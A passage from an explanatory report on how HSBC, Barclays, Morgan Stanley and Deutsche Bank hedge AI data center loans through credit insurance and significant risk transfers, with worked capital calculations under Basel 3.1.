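Prompt payment matters for the same reason. The bank must be able to claim without first suing the borrower or selling the building. The rules require payment "in a timely manner" but don't set a number of days, so it can be unclear whether a policy with a long waiting period qualifies. Banks commonly get a legal opinion on whether a policy qualifies, and may negotiate a shorter waiting period than they would accept for loss protection alone.

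Deductibles, which are common in other insurance, work badly here. Suppose the example bank agreed to bear the first $10 million of any loss. The Basel standards assign that first slice a risk weight of 1,250%, so it would add $125 million of RWA. At 14%, the bank would need $17.5 million of capital for it, most of the $21 million the policy freed. Bearing a percentage of every loss makes more sense. Banks that want to divide losses into slices can use a significant risk transfer (SRT), which has its own capital rules.

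### What changes on January 1, 2027

The UK's version of the latest international capital rules, Basel 3.1, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *PS1/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy statement, reports no substantive changes to the near-final credit risk rules that banks had already seen, so HSBC and its insurers could have taken the new rules into account in October.

The Prudential Regulation Authority is replacing a capital discount for infrastructure loans with an adjustment to each bank's individual requirements, so that losing the discount does not raise the overall capital needed for this lending. The change may not affect many data centers, because the discount was meant for facilities that provide or support essential public services. A data center serving hospitals would be more likely to qualify than one that only trains AI models.

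The new rules could matter more to a bank that counts a data center loan as property lending. Banks will no longer be able to use their own estimates of default risk to calculate capital for income-producing real estate. They will have to use the regulator's standardized weights or, with permission, sort the loans into broad risk categories with fixed weights. They also have to assess by January 1 whether repayment of each existing real estate loan depends mainly on income from the property. A loan on a data center with one tenant could easily meet that description, so whether a bank classifies the loan as property lending or project finance can affect how much insurance would reduce the capital it must hold.

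The simple formula is also less exact for a large bank like HSBC, which uses its own models for much of its lending. For the insured part of a loan, such a bank generally replaces the borrower's chance of default with the insurer's. It must also assume how much it would lose if the insurer failed. Under Basel 3.1, banks can no longer estimate that figure themselves for financial companies and must generally use 45%. The bank in the example expected to lose 35% if the project defaulted, so the higher figure would offset part of the benefit of a safer insurer.

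But the standardized weights still matter to these banks. Basel 3.1 introduces an "output floor", a minimum for a bank's total RWA that will rise to 72.5% of what the standardized approach would produce by 2030. If the floor determined HSBC's capital requirement, the benefit of an insurance policy would depend on how much it lowered the standardized total, even if the bank's own models showed a larger saving.

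### How the protection can fail

The most likely problem is a dispute over a claim. Under English law, a business buying insurance must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If the bank knew before buying the policy that a grid connection was two years late and didn't disclose it, the insurer might be entitled to pay less or, in a serious case, nothing. Banks often negotiate limits on that right, but few would give up cover for a large loan just because some doubt about payment remained.

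Changing the loan can also put the insurance at risk. Construction lenders often extend deadlines or waive a condition when a project runs late, but a policy may require the insurer's consent for important changes. If the bank gives the developer another six months without asking the insurer, it could lose its coverage, even if the extension saves the project.

Every policy also has exclusions, commonly including losses caused by the bank's own misconduct and loans that break sanctions. These seem unlikely to affect an ordinary data center loan. A broader exclusion could leave more of the bank's losses uninsured, but it would also make the policy less likely to qualify for capital relief.

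A policy can also be too short. If the example loan has five years left and the policy three, the bank is uninsured for the last two, including the date when the project has to refinance. The capital rules allow for this by counting only part of the cover:

Cover that counts = insured amount × (t − 0.25) ÷ (T − 0.25)

Here t is the policy's remaining life in years, and T is the loan's remaining life in years, capped at five. The $300 million of cover would count as $300 million × 2.75 ÷ 4.75, or about $174 million. The capital freed would drop from $21 million to about $12 million, and it would keep shrinking as the policy approached its end.

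The bank could plan to renew its insurance, but insurers may refuse when the risk looks worse. Greensill Capital, a company that financed businesses' unpaid invoices, collapsed in March 2021, days after insurance on about $4.6 billion of its lending lapsed. A large bank would not depend on one policy like that, but it could lose cover when it was hard to replace.

The insurer could also fail. The bank would then have a claim on an insolvent company, although UK law puts policyholders ahead of most other unsecured creditors. If several insurers share a policy, each normally owes only its own part, so the others wouldn't have to cover a failed insurer's share.

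A downgrade of the insurer would reduce the capital freed by the insurance, even if the data center was still paying its loan on time. If the example insurer's rating fell from the A range to BBB, its risk weight would rise from 50% to 75%, and the capital freed would halve to $10.5 million.

The substitution formula is cautious in treating the insured part of a loan as if the bank had lent directly to the insurer, because the bank usually loses money on that part only if the borrower and the insurer both fail. The chance of both failing would be tiny if the failures were unrelated, but an AI downturn that bankrupts the borrower could also bring many claims at once against an insurer that covers many data center loans. The formula doesn't measure that connection. A bank can reduce the risk by choosing large insurers with many other lines of business and spreading its policies among them.

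### Whether HSBC needs the capital

HSBC's main measure of capital is its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is shareholders' funds and similar high-quality capital as a percentage of RWA. The ratio has been near the bottom of the bank's target range for most of 2026. According to HSBC's *1Q 2026 update* (2026), it fell by 0.9 percentage points in the first quarter, to 14.0%, because of dividends, higher RWA and the cost of buying the rest of Hang Seng Bank. Kaur told analysts that it had risen to 14.1% by the middle of the year, even after $20 billion of loan growth in the second quarter.

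By September 30, HSBC's common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital ratio had fallen to 13.9%, just below its target range of 14% to 14.5%. HSBC attributed the fall to higher risk-weighted assets, a drop in the value of some debt investments as yields rose, and an earlier share buyback, according to Financial News' *HSBC plans new $1bn buyback as third-quarter pre-tax profit jumps 32%* (2026). Profits offset some of the decline.

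Insuring data center loans would probably barely raise HSBC's capital ratio, although a bank below its target range has reason to want capital relief. If HSBC's RWA are $900 billion, close to the totals it reported in 2025, $20 billion of new loans with a 100% weight would lower the ratio by about 0.3 percentage points. Insuring $1 billion of loans on the terms in the example would free $42 million of capital and raise the ratio by about 0.005 points. To get from 13.9% to 14.0%, HSBC would have to insure about $21 billion of loans, far more than it is likely to have lent to data centers.

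The bank also expects a larger gain from Basel 3.1, which would add 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points on January 1 and take the ratio to 14.3% or 14.4% if nothing else changed. Earlier, it had promised only a "modest benefit", according to KSL. Now Finance's *滙控丨第三季稅前盈利升32% 回購規模維持10億美元* (2026) reports that HSBC does not expect a material reduction in its bank-specific capital requirements and is keeping the same target range. So most of the increase should be extra room above those requirements.

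On the day it reported the 13.9%, HSBC announced that it would buy back up to $1 billion of its own shares. Buying back the full amount would use about 24 times as much capital as the $1 billion insurance deal would free. If HSBC were worried about its overall capital, postponing the buyback would be much easier than negotiating with insurers.

Saving capital could still be a motive on a smaller scale. HSBC wants a return of at least 17% on tangible equity, which is shareholders' funds minus goodwill and other intangible assets. Its corporate and institutional bank earned just over 18% in the first half of 2026. A large data center loan that earned less would lower that return, and insurance could raise the loan's return on capital, as in the example. The people running that business might therefore care about savings too small to show in the group's results.

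All of this is inference. Neither HSBC nor Bloomberg's sources said the bank wanted insurance to free capital, and the evidence is at least as consistent with the bank wanting to limit losses from a few large borrowers.

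## Risk transfers to investors at HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank

On September 18, 2026, about six weeks before HSBC's insurance talks became public, Bloomberg reported that the bank was in preliminary talks about a significant risk transfer (SRT). Investors would share the risk on more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure. The terms, including the size, could still change, according to 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026), a Chinese summary from that evening.

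Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank have considered similar deals. As of early December 2026, news searches found no report that any of the three banks had completed an SRT on data center loans.

### HSBC's plans

At the end of October, Duarte and Baigorri wrote that HSBC "has been working on" the SRT, which could mean anything from early talks to a nearly finished deal. The lack of news since then is weak evidence either way. Banks usually sell SRTs quietly to one or a few investors, according to The Star's *European banks double down on SRT trades* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May.

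HSBC would sell only a small part of the risk. SRTs typically cover 5% to 15% of a loan pool, so on $1 billion of loans, investors would bear the first $50 million to $150 million of losses, which one large fund could take on alone.

HSBC was already familiar with SRTs before any known attempt to hedge its data center loans. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Plans Risk Transfer Linked to £3 Billion of Corporate Loans* (2025) described a planned deal on a mix of investment-grade and riskier company loans. No report of the deal's completion has appeared.

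SRTs on corporate loans are now routine in Europe. They covered 11.1% of such loans at the region's major banks at the end of 2025, up from 6.2% in 2022. Deals on AI-related loans were still a small part of the market in September, as 信報 noted, but the investment firm Crescent Capital told Bloomberg in November that they were growing especially fast.

### A $1 billion example

Most SRTs use a credit-linked note, a bond that repays less if a pool of loans loses money. Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool of data center loans and wants investors to cover the first $100 million of losses. The investors pay the bank $100 million for the note and receive an 11% coupon, or $11 million a year.

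If the pool loses $40 million, the investors absorb all of it, and the note shrinks to $60 million, which is all that remains to cover further losses. If the pool instead loses $130 million, the investors lose their whole $100 million and the bank loses the other $30 million.

The bank can earn a return on the investors' cash, which offsets part of the coupon. If it earns 4% on the $100 million, its net cost is $7 million a year. Under the assumptions in the insurance example (a 1% annual chance of default and a 35% loss after default), the pool's expected losses are $3.5 million a year, nearly all of which would fall on the investors. So the bank pays about $3.5 million a year more than the losses it expects to avoid.

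In return, the bank gets protection against a bad year and some capital relief. It needs no capital for the first $100 million of losses because it already has the investors' cash. If the remaining $900 million had a risk weight of 20%, the pool's risk-weighted assets (RWA) would fall from $1 billion to $180 million. A bank that wants capital equal to 14% of its RWA would free about $115 million.

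But a 20% weight is too optimistic for this pool under the standardized approach. The Basel standards allow a weight as low as 15% for the safest slice of a securitization, a deal that divides a pool's losses into slices. The actual weight depends on how thick the first-loss slice is compared with the pool's own capital requirement. When the slice is thicker than that requirement, the formula is approximately:

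w = 12.5 × K × e^(−(A − K) ÷ K) ÷ (1 − A)

- w is the risk weight of the part the bank keeps.
- K is the capital requirement for the whole pool, set at 8% of its RWA and expressed as a share of the loans. For loans with a 100% weight, it is 0.08.
- A is the share of the pool that investors cover, here 0.10.

The result is about 87%. The pool's RWA would fall only to about $779 million, freeing $31 million of capital. To reach a 20% weight, the bank would have to transfer roughly the first $230 million of losses to investors, or start with safer loans with an average risk weight of about 58%.

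A large bank like HSBC could free more capital if its own models gave the loans low risk weights, as they might for finished buildings leased to strong tenants. Freeing capital is much harder with loans to projects still under construction. If the original loans had a 130% weight, the part the bank kept would too, and transferring the first $100 million of losses to investors would free only $18 million of capital. Insuring 60% of the same loans with an A-rated insurer would free about $67 million.

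The risk weight therefore strongly affects how cheaply the SRT frees capital. The extra $3.5 million a year is about 3% of the capital freed at a 20% weight, but 11% at an 87% weight. The equivalent for the insurance described earlier was about 6%. All these prices are invented, and a real deal would have other costs. The example also leaves out the UK requirement that the bank keep at least 5% of the risk alongside its investors.

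### How an SRT compares with insurance

An SRT protects the bank better than insurance does against small losses, but less well against very large ones. The table shows what the bank would lose on the $1 billion pool if it transferred the first $100 million of losses to investors or insured 60% of every loan.

| Total loss on the pool | Bank's loss with the SRT | Bank's loss with insurance |
|---|---|---|
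| $40 million | None | $16 million |
| $130 million | $30 million | $52 million |
| $167 million | $67 million | $67 million |
| $400 million | $300 million | $160 million |

The two kinds of protection pay the same amount at a loss of about $167 million. Above that, the SRT pays nothing more, while the insurers still owe 60 cents of each additional dollar lost. This matters for data centers because several projects could fail together if demand for AI computing fell.

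The SRT makes payment more certain than insurance does, though, because the bank has the investors' money from the start. Investors can still dispute how the bank calculates a loss, but the bank keeps the cash in the meantime, whereas an insurer would keep it during a dispute over a claim.

Some of the risk can also return to the banking system, because private credit funds and hedge funds buy many SRTs and some borrow from banks to do so. If a fund borrowed $60 million of the $100 million in the example and losses on the pool then used up the full $100 million, the bank that lent to the fund could lose money. Bill Ledger, who used to run JPMorgan's credit portfolio group, said in The Star that regulators should examine this lending. He also mentioned rollover risk, the danger that a bank can't replace its protection on acceptable terms when it ends. Banks that buy insurance also face this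 risk.

### Why a few large loans are hard to place

A $1 billion pool could hold 1,000 company loans of $1 million each or five data center loans of $200 million each. If every loan has a 1% annual chance of default and the lender loses 35% of any loan that defaults, the two pools have the same expected loss, but investors would view them very differently.

In the pool of company loans, each default costs $350,000. Over five years, losses would average about $17 million and would rarely exceed $25 million if the defaults were unrelated. It would take 286 defaults to wipe out the investors' $100 million.

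In the data center pool, a single default would cost investors $70 million, more than the $55 million of coupons they could collect over the full five years. Two defaults would cost them their entire investment. Even if defaults were unrelated, the chance of at least one within five years would be about 22%.

Data center defaults are also likely to be correlated, because several borrowers may share a tenant or a power grid. heise online's *FT: Deutsche Bank seeks way out of AI financing risk* raises the possibility that the whole industry, not just one borrower, struggles to make payments. Company loans can also default together in a recession, but a pool spread across food producers, retailers and manufacturers draws income from several industries.

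Investors also have to study each lease, grid connection and construction contract when a deal covers five data centers. For a pool of 1,000 company loans, they can rely largely on credit ratings and the bank's record of past defaults, but there are few past defaults on AI data centers to learn from.

All this probably leads investors to ask for higher returns. In November, BBVA was finalizing an SRT on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies at roughly 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to now財經. That is close to the terms in the $1 billion example, so an 11% coupon may be too low for a handful of data center loans. In early 2026, the credit research firm Octus wrote in its *SRT Weekly Wrap* that managers able to do detailed credit work could still earn percentage returns in the high teens on SRTs.

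The number of possible buyers is also limited. A European Central Bank working paper identified 65 non-bank investors in SRTs. Together, these investors held nearly two-thirds of the SRTs that European banks issued from 2018 through 2024. A fund that already owns data center debt may not want more, even at a high coupon.

Still, investors do buy SRTs on fairly small pools of project loans. NatWest completed one in 2024 on about 40 renewable energy loans worth £1.1 billion, according to *Synthetic Risk Transfer (SRT), Deutsche Bank’s €2 B DKB Deal*, an article from the commercial research service Enki AI. The average loan was about 2.5% of the pool, compared with 20% in the five-loan example. A bank with only $1 billion of data center loans could get closer to NatWest's mix by including small shares of many loans, if it has lent to enough projects.

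### Morgan Stanley's talks in 2025

Morgan Stanley was considering an SRT on data center loans nine months before HSBC's plan became public. *Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* (Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo, Bloomberg, December 4, 2025) reported that the bank had held preliminary talks with potential investors about loans to businesses involved in AI infrastructure. The bank was also considering other hedges and selling some of the exposure to other lenders. Morgan Stanley declined to comment, and the unnamed sources said there might be no deal.

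The article doesn't give the size of the pool. Morgan Stanley's public deals are a poor guide to it, because a bank that arranges debt sells most or all of it to investors, and the deal amounts don't show how much risk the bank kept. In October 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt for Meta's Hyperion project. It also led bond sales for TeraWulf and two other companies that were building data centers.

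Duarte and colleagues write that lenders also appeared to be protecting themselves with credit default swaps on Oracle, a software company that had borrowed heavily to expand in AI. The price of these swaps had risen sharply, and Morgan Stanley's researchers thought that banks and other lenders financing construction loans tied to Oracle were probably a key reason. The swaps would pay out only if Oracle defaulted, whereas an SRT on the construction loans could also cover losses from construction delays.

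A year later, it is still unclear whether Morgan Stanley went ahead. Looser US capital requirements have reduced American banks' incentive to sell SRTs, which is a reason to doubt that it did. But in early 2026 Octus described data center SRTs as a real part of the upcoming supply, with many coming from US and Canadian banks that were reaching their internal limits on this lending. Looser capital rules would not remove those limits, so Morgan Stanley could still have had good reason to sell one.

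### Deutsche Bank's project finance loans

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Deutsche Bank, which had lent billions for data centers, was exploring ways to hedge that lending. The options included an SRT on some of the debt and shorting AI stocks (betting that their prices will fall), according to TipRanks' *Deutsche Bank exploring hedges for data center exposure, FT reports*.

Shorting AI stocks is a crude hedge for a data center loan. If the stocks fell because investors expected less demand for computing, the bank's gains might offset losses on its data center loans. But a project can default because it lacks a grid connection while AI stocks are rising, and the bank would then lose money on both the loan and the hedge.

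Beinsure gave a more specific figure in October 2026, writing that Deutsche Bank had considered a risk transfer on €2 billion of project finance loans, but it did not say when the bank had done so. The figure probably came from Bloomberg, because Beinsure was summarizing the Bloomberg story on HSBC, which names Deutsche Bank among the lenders making similar moves.

The context suggests that the €2 billion pool includes some data center loans, but nobody has reported what share. The deal would cover €200 million of data center lending, less than the HSBC plan, if they made up a tenth of the pool, and roughly twice HSBC's minimum if they made up all of it. It is also unclear whether this deal was the SRT in the Financial Times report or a separate plan, and whether it went ahead.

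Deutsche Bank has been involved in two other SRTs of almost the same size, but neither should count as evidence about data centers. 吳 (2026) reported in *德意志銀行擬轉移20億美元基金貸款風險 強化資本管理* at the start of October 2026 that the bank was planning an SRT on about $2 billion of short-term loans to investment funds. In June, according to Enki AI, it arranged one on €2 billion of renewable energy loans for another German bank, DKB. Those loans belonged to DKB, so the deal did not reduce Deutsche Bank's own lending risk.

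The bank has said it wants to do more of these deals. Its finance chief, Raja Akram, told analysts in July 2026 that it would launch a new SRT platform in the second half of the year to create extra capital capacity. His remark, as 吳 reports it, did not mention data centers.

### Why HSBC might approach both investors and insurers

HSBC has not explained why it approached both groups. The simplest explanation is that it wanted to compare prices. now財經 reported in November that SRT investors were asking for better terms because banks were selling so many deals and credit markets were more volatile. Duarte and Shaw noted that some insurers were close to their limits for data centers. A bank that depended on only one of these markets could find it closed or too expensive when it needed protection.

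HSBC might also want to use insurance and SRTs for different loans. If one loan made up a fifth of the SRT pool, the bank could take it out and ask several insurers to cover it. The rest of the pool would be more varied and easier to sell to investors. This would fit the shift in HSBC's talks with insurers from an all-data-center portfolio to a series of separate deals, but Bloomberg's sources did not say the bank had divided its loans this way.

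Alternatively, the data center portfolio HSBC first showed to insurers may have been the same $1 billion pool it offered to SRT investors. If so, the bank may have been seeking two quotes for the same risk, and would have had reason to choose only one because paying twice to cover the same losses would make little sense.

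## Barclays' larger request and how HSBC's differs

Barclays, also based in London, has been seeking insurance on a much larger amount. At the end of October 2026, Duarte and Shaw reported that the bank wanted default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt and had spent the previous few weeks asking insurers how much of the risk they would take. Its reported aim was to make room for more lending as hyperscalers' need for money grew.

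The sources were anonymous because the discussions were private. They described the talks as exploratory and said Barclays had not settled the size or timing of any deal. As of early December, news searches found no report that Barclays had bought the insurance.

Bloomberg did not identify the borrowers or say what kind of loans they had. A loan to Meta, a loan to a project company that rents a building to Meta, and a loan secured by a neocloud's chips could all count as debt for AI infrastructure, but their risks are very different.

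### Why the insured amount is not simply $5 billion

One source said that Barclays wanted insurers to cover more than 50% of the credit risk on some of the facilities. (A facility is an agreement that lets a borrower draw up to a set amount.) It is tempting to halve the $10 billion and conclude that insurers would take on about $5 billion. But nobody has reported how much of the debt is in those facilities or what share Barclays wants to insure on the others. The calculation needs both:

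Insured amount = D × [s × c + (1 − s) × d]

- D is the total debt, here $10 billion.
- s is the share of the debt in facilities where Barclays wants more than 50% cover.
- c is the cover on those facilities.
- d is the cover on the rest.

These invented cases all fit what Bloomberg reported:

| Debt with more than 50% cover (s) | Cover on that debt (c) | Cover on the rest (d) | Insured amount |
|---|---|---|---|
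| 20% | 60% | 10% | $2.0 billion |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | $3.6 billion |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | $5.4 billion |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | $8.0 billion |

The $10 billion is most likely the size of the loans. If it is instead the amount of cover Barclays wants, and the average cover is 60%, the loans would total about $16.7 billion. Insurers may also offer less cover than Barclays asks for.

### Barclays' data center lending

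Barclays reported its third-quarter results on October 22, a week before the Bloomberg story. News searches found neither a total for its data center lending nor any comment on the subject from the results or the earnings call. The $10 billion is the best guide to the size of this business, but Barclays could have lent less. Banks sometimes ask about insurance before they commit to a loan, so the figure could include loans it was only considering.

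Barclays' role in individual AI financings is as hard to measure as HSBC's, but Andrew Ashman, who runs the team that arranges its loans in the Asia-Pacific region, has discussed the market there. In an interview published on September 1 by the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), he said that banks in the region were reporting very high exposure to data centers. He expected them to favor borrowers they already knew or deals that paid more. Data center loans in the region had reached a record $15 billion for the year to date, 27% more than in the same period of 2025. The debt Barclays wants to insure equals about two thirds of that, although nobody has said how much of it is in Asia.

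Ashman's comments suggest one reason for wanting insurance. If other lenders are close to their limits, a bank that arranges a large loan may have to keep more of it than it intended.

For example, a bank might commit $1 billion to a project and plan to keep $200 million. If it can sell only $500 million, it still has $500 million on its books. Insuring 60% of that would leave it with $200 million of uninsured lending, the amount it planned to keep. This could explain why Barclays was seeking to insure a high percentage of only some facilities, but neither Ashman nor Bloomberg's sources made that connection.

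Investors outside the banks were also struggling with the volume of debt. Three days before the Barclays story, Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed right now" because it lacked a good way to offload the risk. A measure of Meta's credit risk had reached a record high the previous week. Banks have more reason to seek quotes from insurers when hedging a company's debt in financial markets becomes more expensive.

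### How much insurance could matter to each bank

Potential data center losses look much larger for Barclays than for HSBC. Barclays' third-quarter profit was £2.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). If a fifth of the $10 billion defaulted and Barclays lost 35% of the defaulted amount, it would lose $700 million. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is £540 million, or nearly a quarter of that profit. Insuring 60% of every loan would cut the loss to about £215 million.

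The same default rate on HSBC's $1 billion pool would cost it $70 million before any protection, less than 1% of its pre-tax profit for the quarter. The gap between the banks is wide, though HSBC's true loss could be larger if it has other data center loans.

Insurance could also free noticeably more capital at Barclays than at HSBC. On the terms used earlier, with 60% cover from an A-rated insurer, insuring $10 billion of loans would free about $420 million. That would support another $3 billion of uninsured loans with a 100% risk weight. If Barclays has about £360 billion of risk-weighted assets, close to the totals it reported in 2025, its capital ratio would rise by roughly 0.09 percentage points. HSBC's would rise by about 0.005 points if it insured $1 billion.

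Even so, Barclays does not appear to be short of capital. It announced a £500 million share buyback with its results (onvista, *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht*, 2026). Analysts expected its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio to be 14.2% for the full year, above its target of 13% to 14% (杨, *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, 2026).

Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) announcement gives a lower CET1 ratio, 12.4% on September 30, for Barclays Bank PLC. That company is a subsidiary, so its ratio covers only part of the group and is not comparable with HSBC's group ratio of 13.9%.

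The "capacity" Barclays wants may therefore have more to do with its limits on lending to one client or industry. At the invented premium of 0.8% used earlier, $6 billion of cover would cost $48 million a year. That would be a lot to pay for capital the bank did not need, but it could be worthwhile if it let Barclays keep lending to an important client.

### The two requests compared

The table combines what Duarte and Shaw reported about Barclays with what Duarte and Baigorri reported about HSBC.

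| | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of debt | More than $10 billion | Undisclosed |
| Type of loan | AI infrastructure debt; borrowers and loan structures undisclosed | A series of project finance loans, some tied to AI infrastructure |
| Share to be insured | More than 50% on some facilities; undisclosed for the others | Undisclosed |
| Purpose | To make room for more lending, as reported by Bloomberg | Normal portfolio management, according to the bank |
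| Importance of data center lending to the bank | Undisclosed | Small and not a significant part of its growth plans, according to the bank; total undisclosed |
| Stage of talks | Exploratory, with size and timing undecided | Preliminary, and may not lead to a deal |
| Response to the press | Declined to comment | Described the plans as normal and its exposure as small |
| Insurers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
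| Other hedges reported for data center loans | Undisclosed | A significant risk transfer (SRT) on more than $1 billion of loans |

The amounts are the hardest part to compare because the $1 billion figure is for HSBC's SRT. The series of loans HSBC discussed with insurers could be smaller or larger, so the figure doesn't show that Barclays' request is ten times as large as HSBC's.

The types of loan may overlap more than the table suggests, because Bloomberg's description of Barclays' facilities is broad enough that they could include project finance. But everything in the Barclays request is connected to AI, while HSBC's series also includes other projects. An insurer that has reached its limit on data center risk could still be interested in some of HSBC's loans.

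The lack of reports of other hedges at Barclays is only weak evidence that it has none. The bank has sold SRTs on its corporate loans for years through a program called Colonnade, and it could include data center borrowers in a broader pool without attracting much attention.

### Whether Barclays is expanding while HSBC cuts back

The two stories could mean that Barclays wants to lend more to data centers while HSBC is trimming a small exposure. The evidence for this is reasonably good for Barclays but much weaker for HSBC.

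The Barclays plan is reportedly meant to make room for more lending, and the bank has a commercial reason to want the business. Its investment bank brought in £3.13 billion in the third quarter, less than the £3.32 billion analysts had expected, and onvista described the division's income as roughly flat. More AI lending could bring it other work from the same clients.

In HSBC's case, the main evidence is Kaur's remark about growth. If the bank isn't counting on data center lending to grow, it has less need to free up capacity for more of these loans.

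But HSBC described its own plans in very general terms, and Barclays has not confirmed the aim that Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg also mentions in both stories that such protection can free capital for new business, a general benefit that could apply to HSBC as easily as to Barclays.

HSBC has approached both insurers and SRT investors, which is another reason for doubt. A bank that only wanted to shrink a small group of loans could stop making new ones and wait for borrowers to refinance, which would take less work and avoid the cost of buying protection. HSBC may have a few loans that are large enough to worry about, or it may want to keep lending to the same clients. Chief executive Georges Elhedery has described HSBC as a big infrastructure financing house, which fits the second possibility.

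Barclays is expanding selectively. In April, its chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said the bank was "constraining lending to certain structured finance counterparties", according to Private Banker International. Barclays was also reducing its exposure to heavily indebted companies with credit ratings below investment grade, according to an automated summary of that month's earnings call on MarketBeat (2026). Some neoclouds fit that description, so any growth in its AI lending may favor projects with stronger tenants or guarantees.

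Later in the year, Private Banker International reported that HSBC was retreating from riskier private credit lending, but this retreat was also selective. A person inside the bank said its interest in the sector remained strong, and HSBC said it would keep supporting deals for its most important clients.

Both banks had recently lost money when Market Financial Solutions, a British company that made short-term property loans, collapsed amid fraud allegations. Barclays set aside £228 million for related losses. HSBC took a $400 million charge on its indirect exposure through Atlas SP, which had lent to the company and is owned by the investment firm Apollo. Losses like these can make a bank want more protection whether or not it plans to grow.

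The biggest problem is the lack of figures for HSBC's data center loans. Insurance and SRTs both leave the loans with the bank, so buying protection does not show whether its lending will rise or fall. Suppose HSBC has $2 billion of data center loans and insures $600 million, which cuts its uninsured exposure to $1.4 billion. If it then lends another $800 million without insurance, its total lending rises to $2.8 billion and its uninsured exposure to $2.2 billion, more than before it bought the insurance.

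Barclays faces the same uncertainty. It could insure half of its $10 billion, find that few new projects meet its standards, and end up with much less AI risk than before.

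## How much data center credit insurers can take

Some insurers already cover about as much data center lending as they are willing to. In May 2026, the insurance broker Willis published a survey in which several providers of non-trade credit insurance said they were "approaching sector limits" or "already full on data center exposure". Duarte and Shaw quoted the survey in their story on Barclays and reported that credit insurers had taken on more of this risk as construction sped up.

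### How serious the shortage is

Duarte and Shaw don't say how many insurers answered, how many they meant by "several", or how much the insurers' exposure had grown. Willis's survey a year earlier covered 75 insurers, according to *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025* (Ashworth, 2025). If the 2026 survey was about as large, four insurers at their limit would hardly matter, but twenty would, especially if they were the ones that most often cover project finance.

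Alex Wolfson of Marsh, a rival broker, had said much the same in April, which makes the finding more believable. But both firms earn money by finding cover for clients, and a shortage makes that service more valuable.

Reports on the wider market express much less concern. Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, said in January 2026 that increased capacity had "largely matched" higher demand from banks and companies during 2025. In March, Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026) described growing competition between insurers, with premiums often falling well below their historic share of the bank's margin on the loan.

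But these reports cover many kinds of risk, including copper mines and loans to governments. An insurer can be eager to insure another wind farm and still refuse a data center. The shortage therefore seems specific to data centers, which makes it a bigger problem for Barclays than for HSBC.

### Barclays' request and the size of the market

The best figures on this market come from a survey of 46 banks by the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM), a trade group for the people who manage banks' loan risks (*2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance*, 2026). In June 2025, insurers covered $192 billion of the banks' exposure on loans and other transactions worth $440 billion.

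At the 60% cover assumed earlier, Barclays would need $6 billion of insurance for its $10 billion of debt.

| Part of the market | Amount | Barclays' $6 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All insured exposure, June 2025 | $192 billion | 3% |
| Growth in insured exposure during 2024 | $29 billion | 20% |
| Insured project finance, end of 2024 | $28.2 billion | 21% |
| Insured exposure of banks in Western Europe outside the EU, June 2025 | $25 billion | 24% |

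Barclays' request is small compared with the whole market but very large for one bank in one industry. The project finance comparison is imperfect because that total includes power stations and toll roads. Some of Barclays' debt may also not be project finance. IACPM does not give a separate figure for data centers.

HSBC would probably need much less. Covering 60% of a portfolio the size of its $1 billion SRT pool would take $600 million of insurance, about 2% of insured project finance.

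The market had also stopped growing by mid-2025. GTR's *Banks' use of credit insurance falters, pausing growth run* links this to new EU capital rules, which reduced the benefit of insurance for large banks that use their own risk models. Similar UK rules take effect in January 2027, so some British banks may want less insurance for capital reasons. Insurers would still have little extra room for data center loans if they kept the same limits on that industry.

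### How much insurers will cover on one loan

Gallagher reported that insurers could together offer more than $4 billion on a single transaction with a government borrower, with cover for privately owned borrowers "not far behind". Those amounts would be enough for almost any data center loan if they applied to non-trade lending, but Gallagher tracks that lending separately because many insurers offer different amounts for it.

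An insurer's advertised maximum can also be much more than it normally commits. Ashworth, who works for Willis, argued, for example, that an insurer that only ever commits $30 million or $50 million to a political risk deal has no need for a theoretical maximum of $150 million. Ashworth noted that typical commitments in trade credit were smaller.

As a rough guide, a bank that wanted to cover 60% of a $500 million loan would need six insurers at $50 million each or ten at $30 million. Barclays would need 120 to 200 commitments of that size to cover its $6 billion. Split evenly among 75 insurers, that would be $80 million each. If only 25 were willing to cover data centers, each would have to take $240 million from Barclays alone.

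### Why insurers run out of room

A credit insurer typically limits how much it could lose on one loan, one company and one industry. Suppose an insurer limits itself to $50 million on any loan, $150 million on any company and $400 million on data centers, and covers the full $50 million on each loan. Once it has covered three loans for buildings that Meta rents, it can't cover a fourth, even though each loan is to a different project company. After eight data center loans of any kind, it has to turn down the rest.

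The company limit works only if the insurer knows which companies it is exposed to. Financing through special-purpose companies hides who is behind the risk, according to *Data centres are credit market's exposure of the decade* (Recamara, 2026), which attributes the description in its title to the reinsurance broker Willis Re. One project can also involve credit, property, cyber and surety insurance at once, where surety is a guarantee that a contractor will finish its work. If a contractor failed, an insurance group might have to pay on the surety bond and also pay the bank if the delay caused a default.

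Shared tenants also increase the capital an insurer needs. Suppose an insurer has 20 policies, each covering $20 million of a different data center loan. Each loan has a 1% chance of defaulting in a year, and each default costs the insurer 35% of the amount covered, or $7 million.

- If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of three or more in a year is about 1 in 1,000.
- If ten of the loans depend on one tenant and default only together, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of losing at least $70 million.

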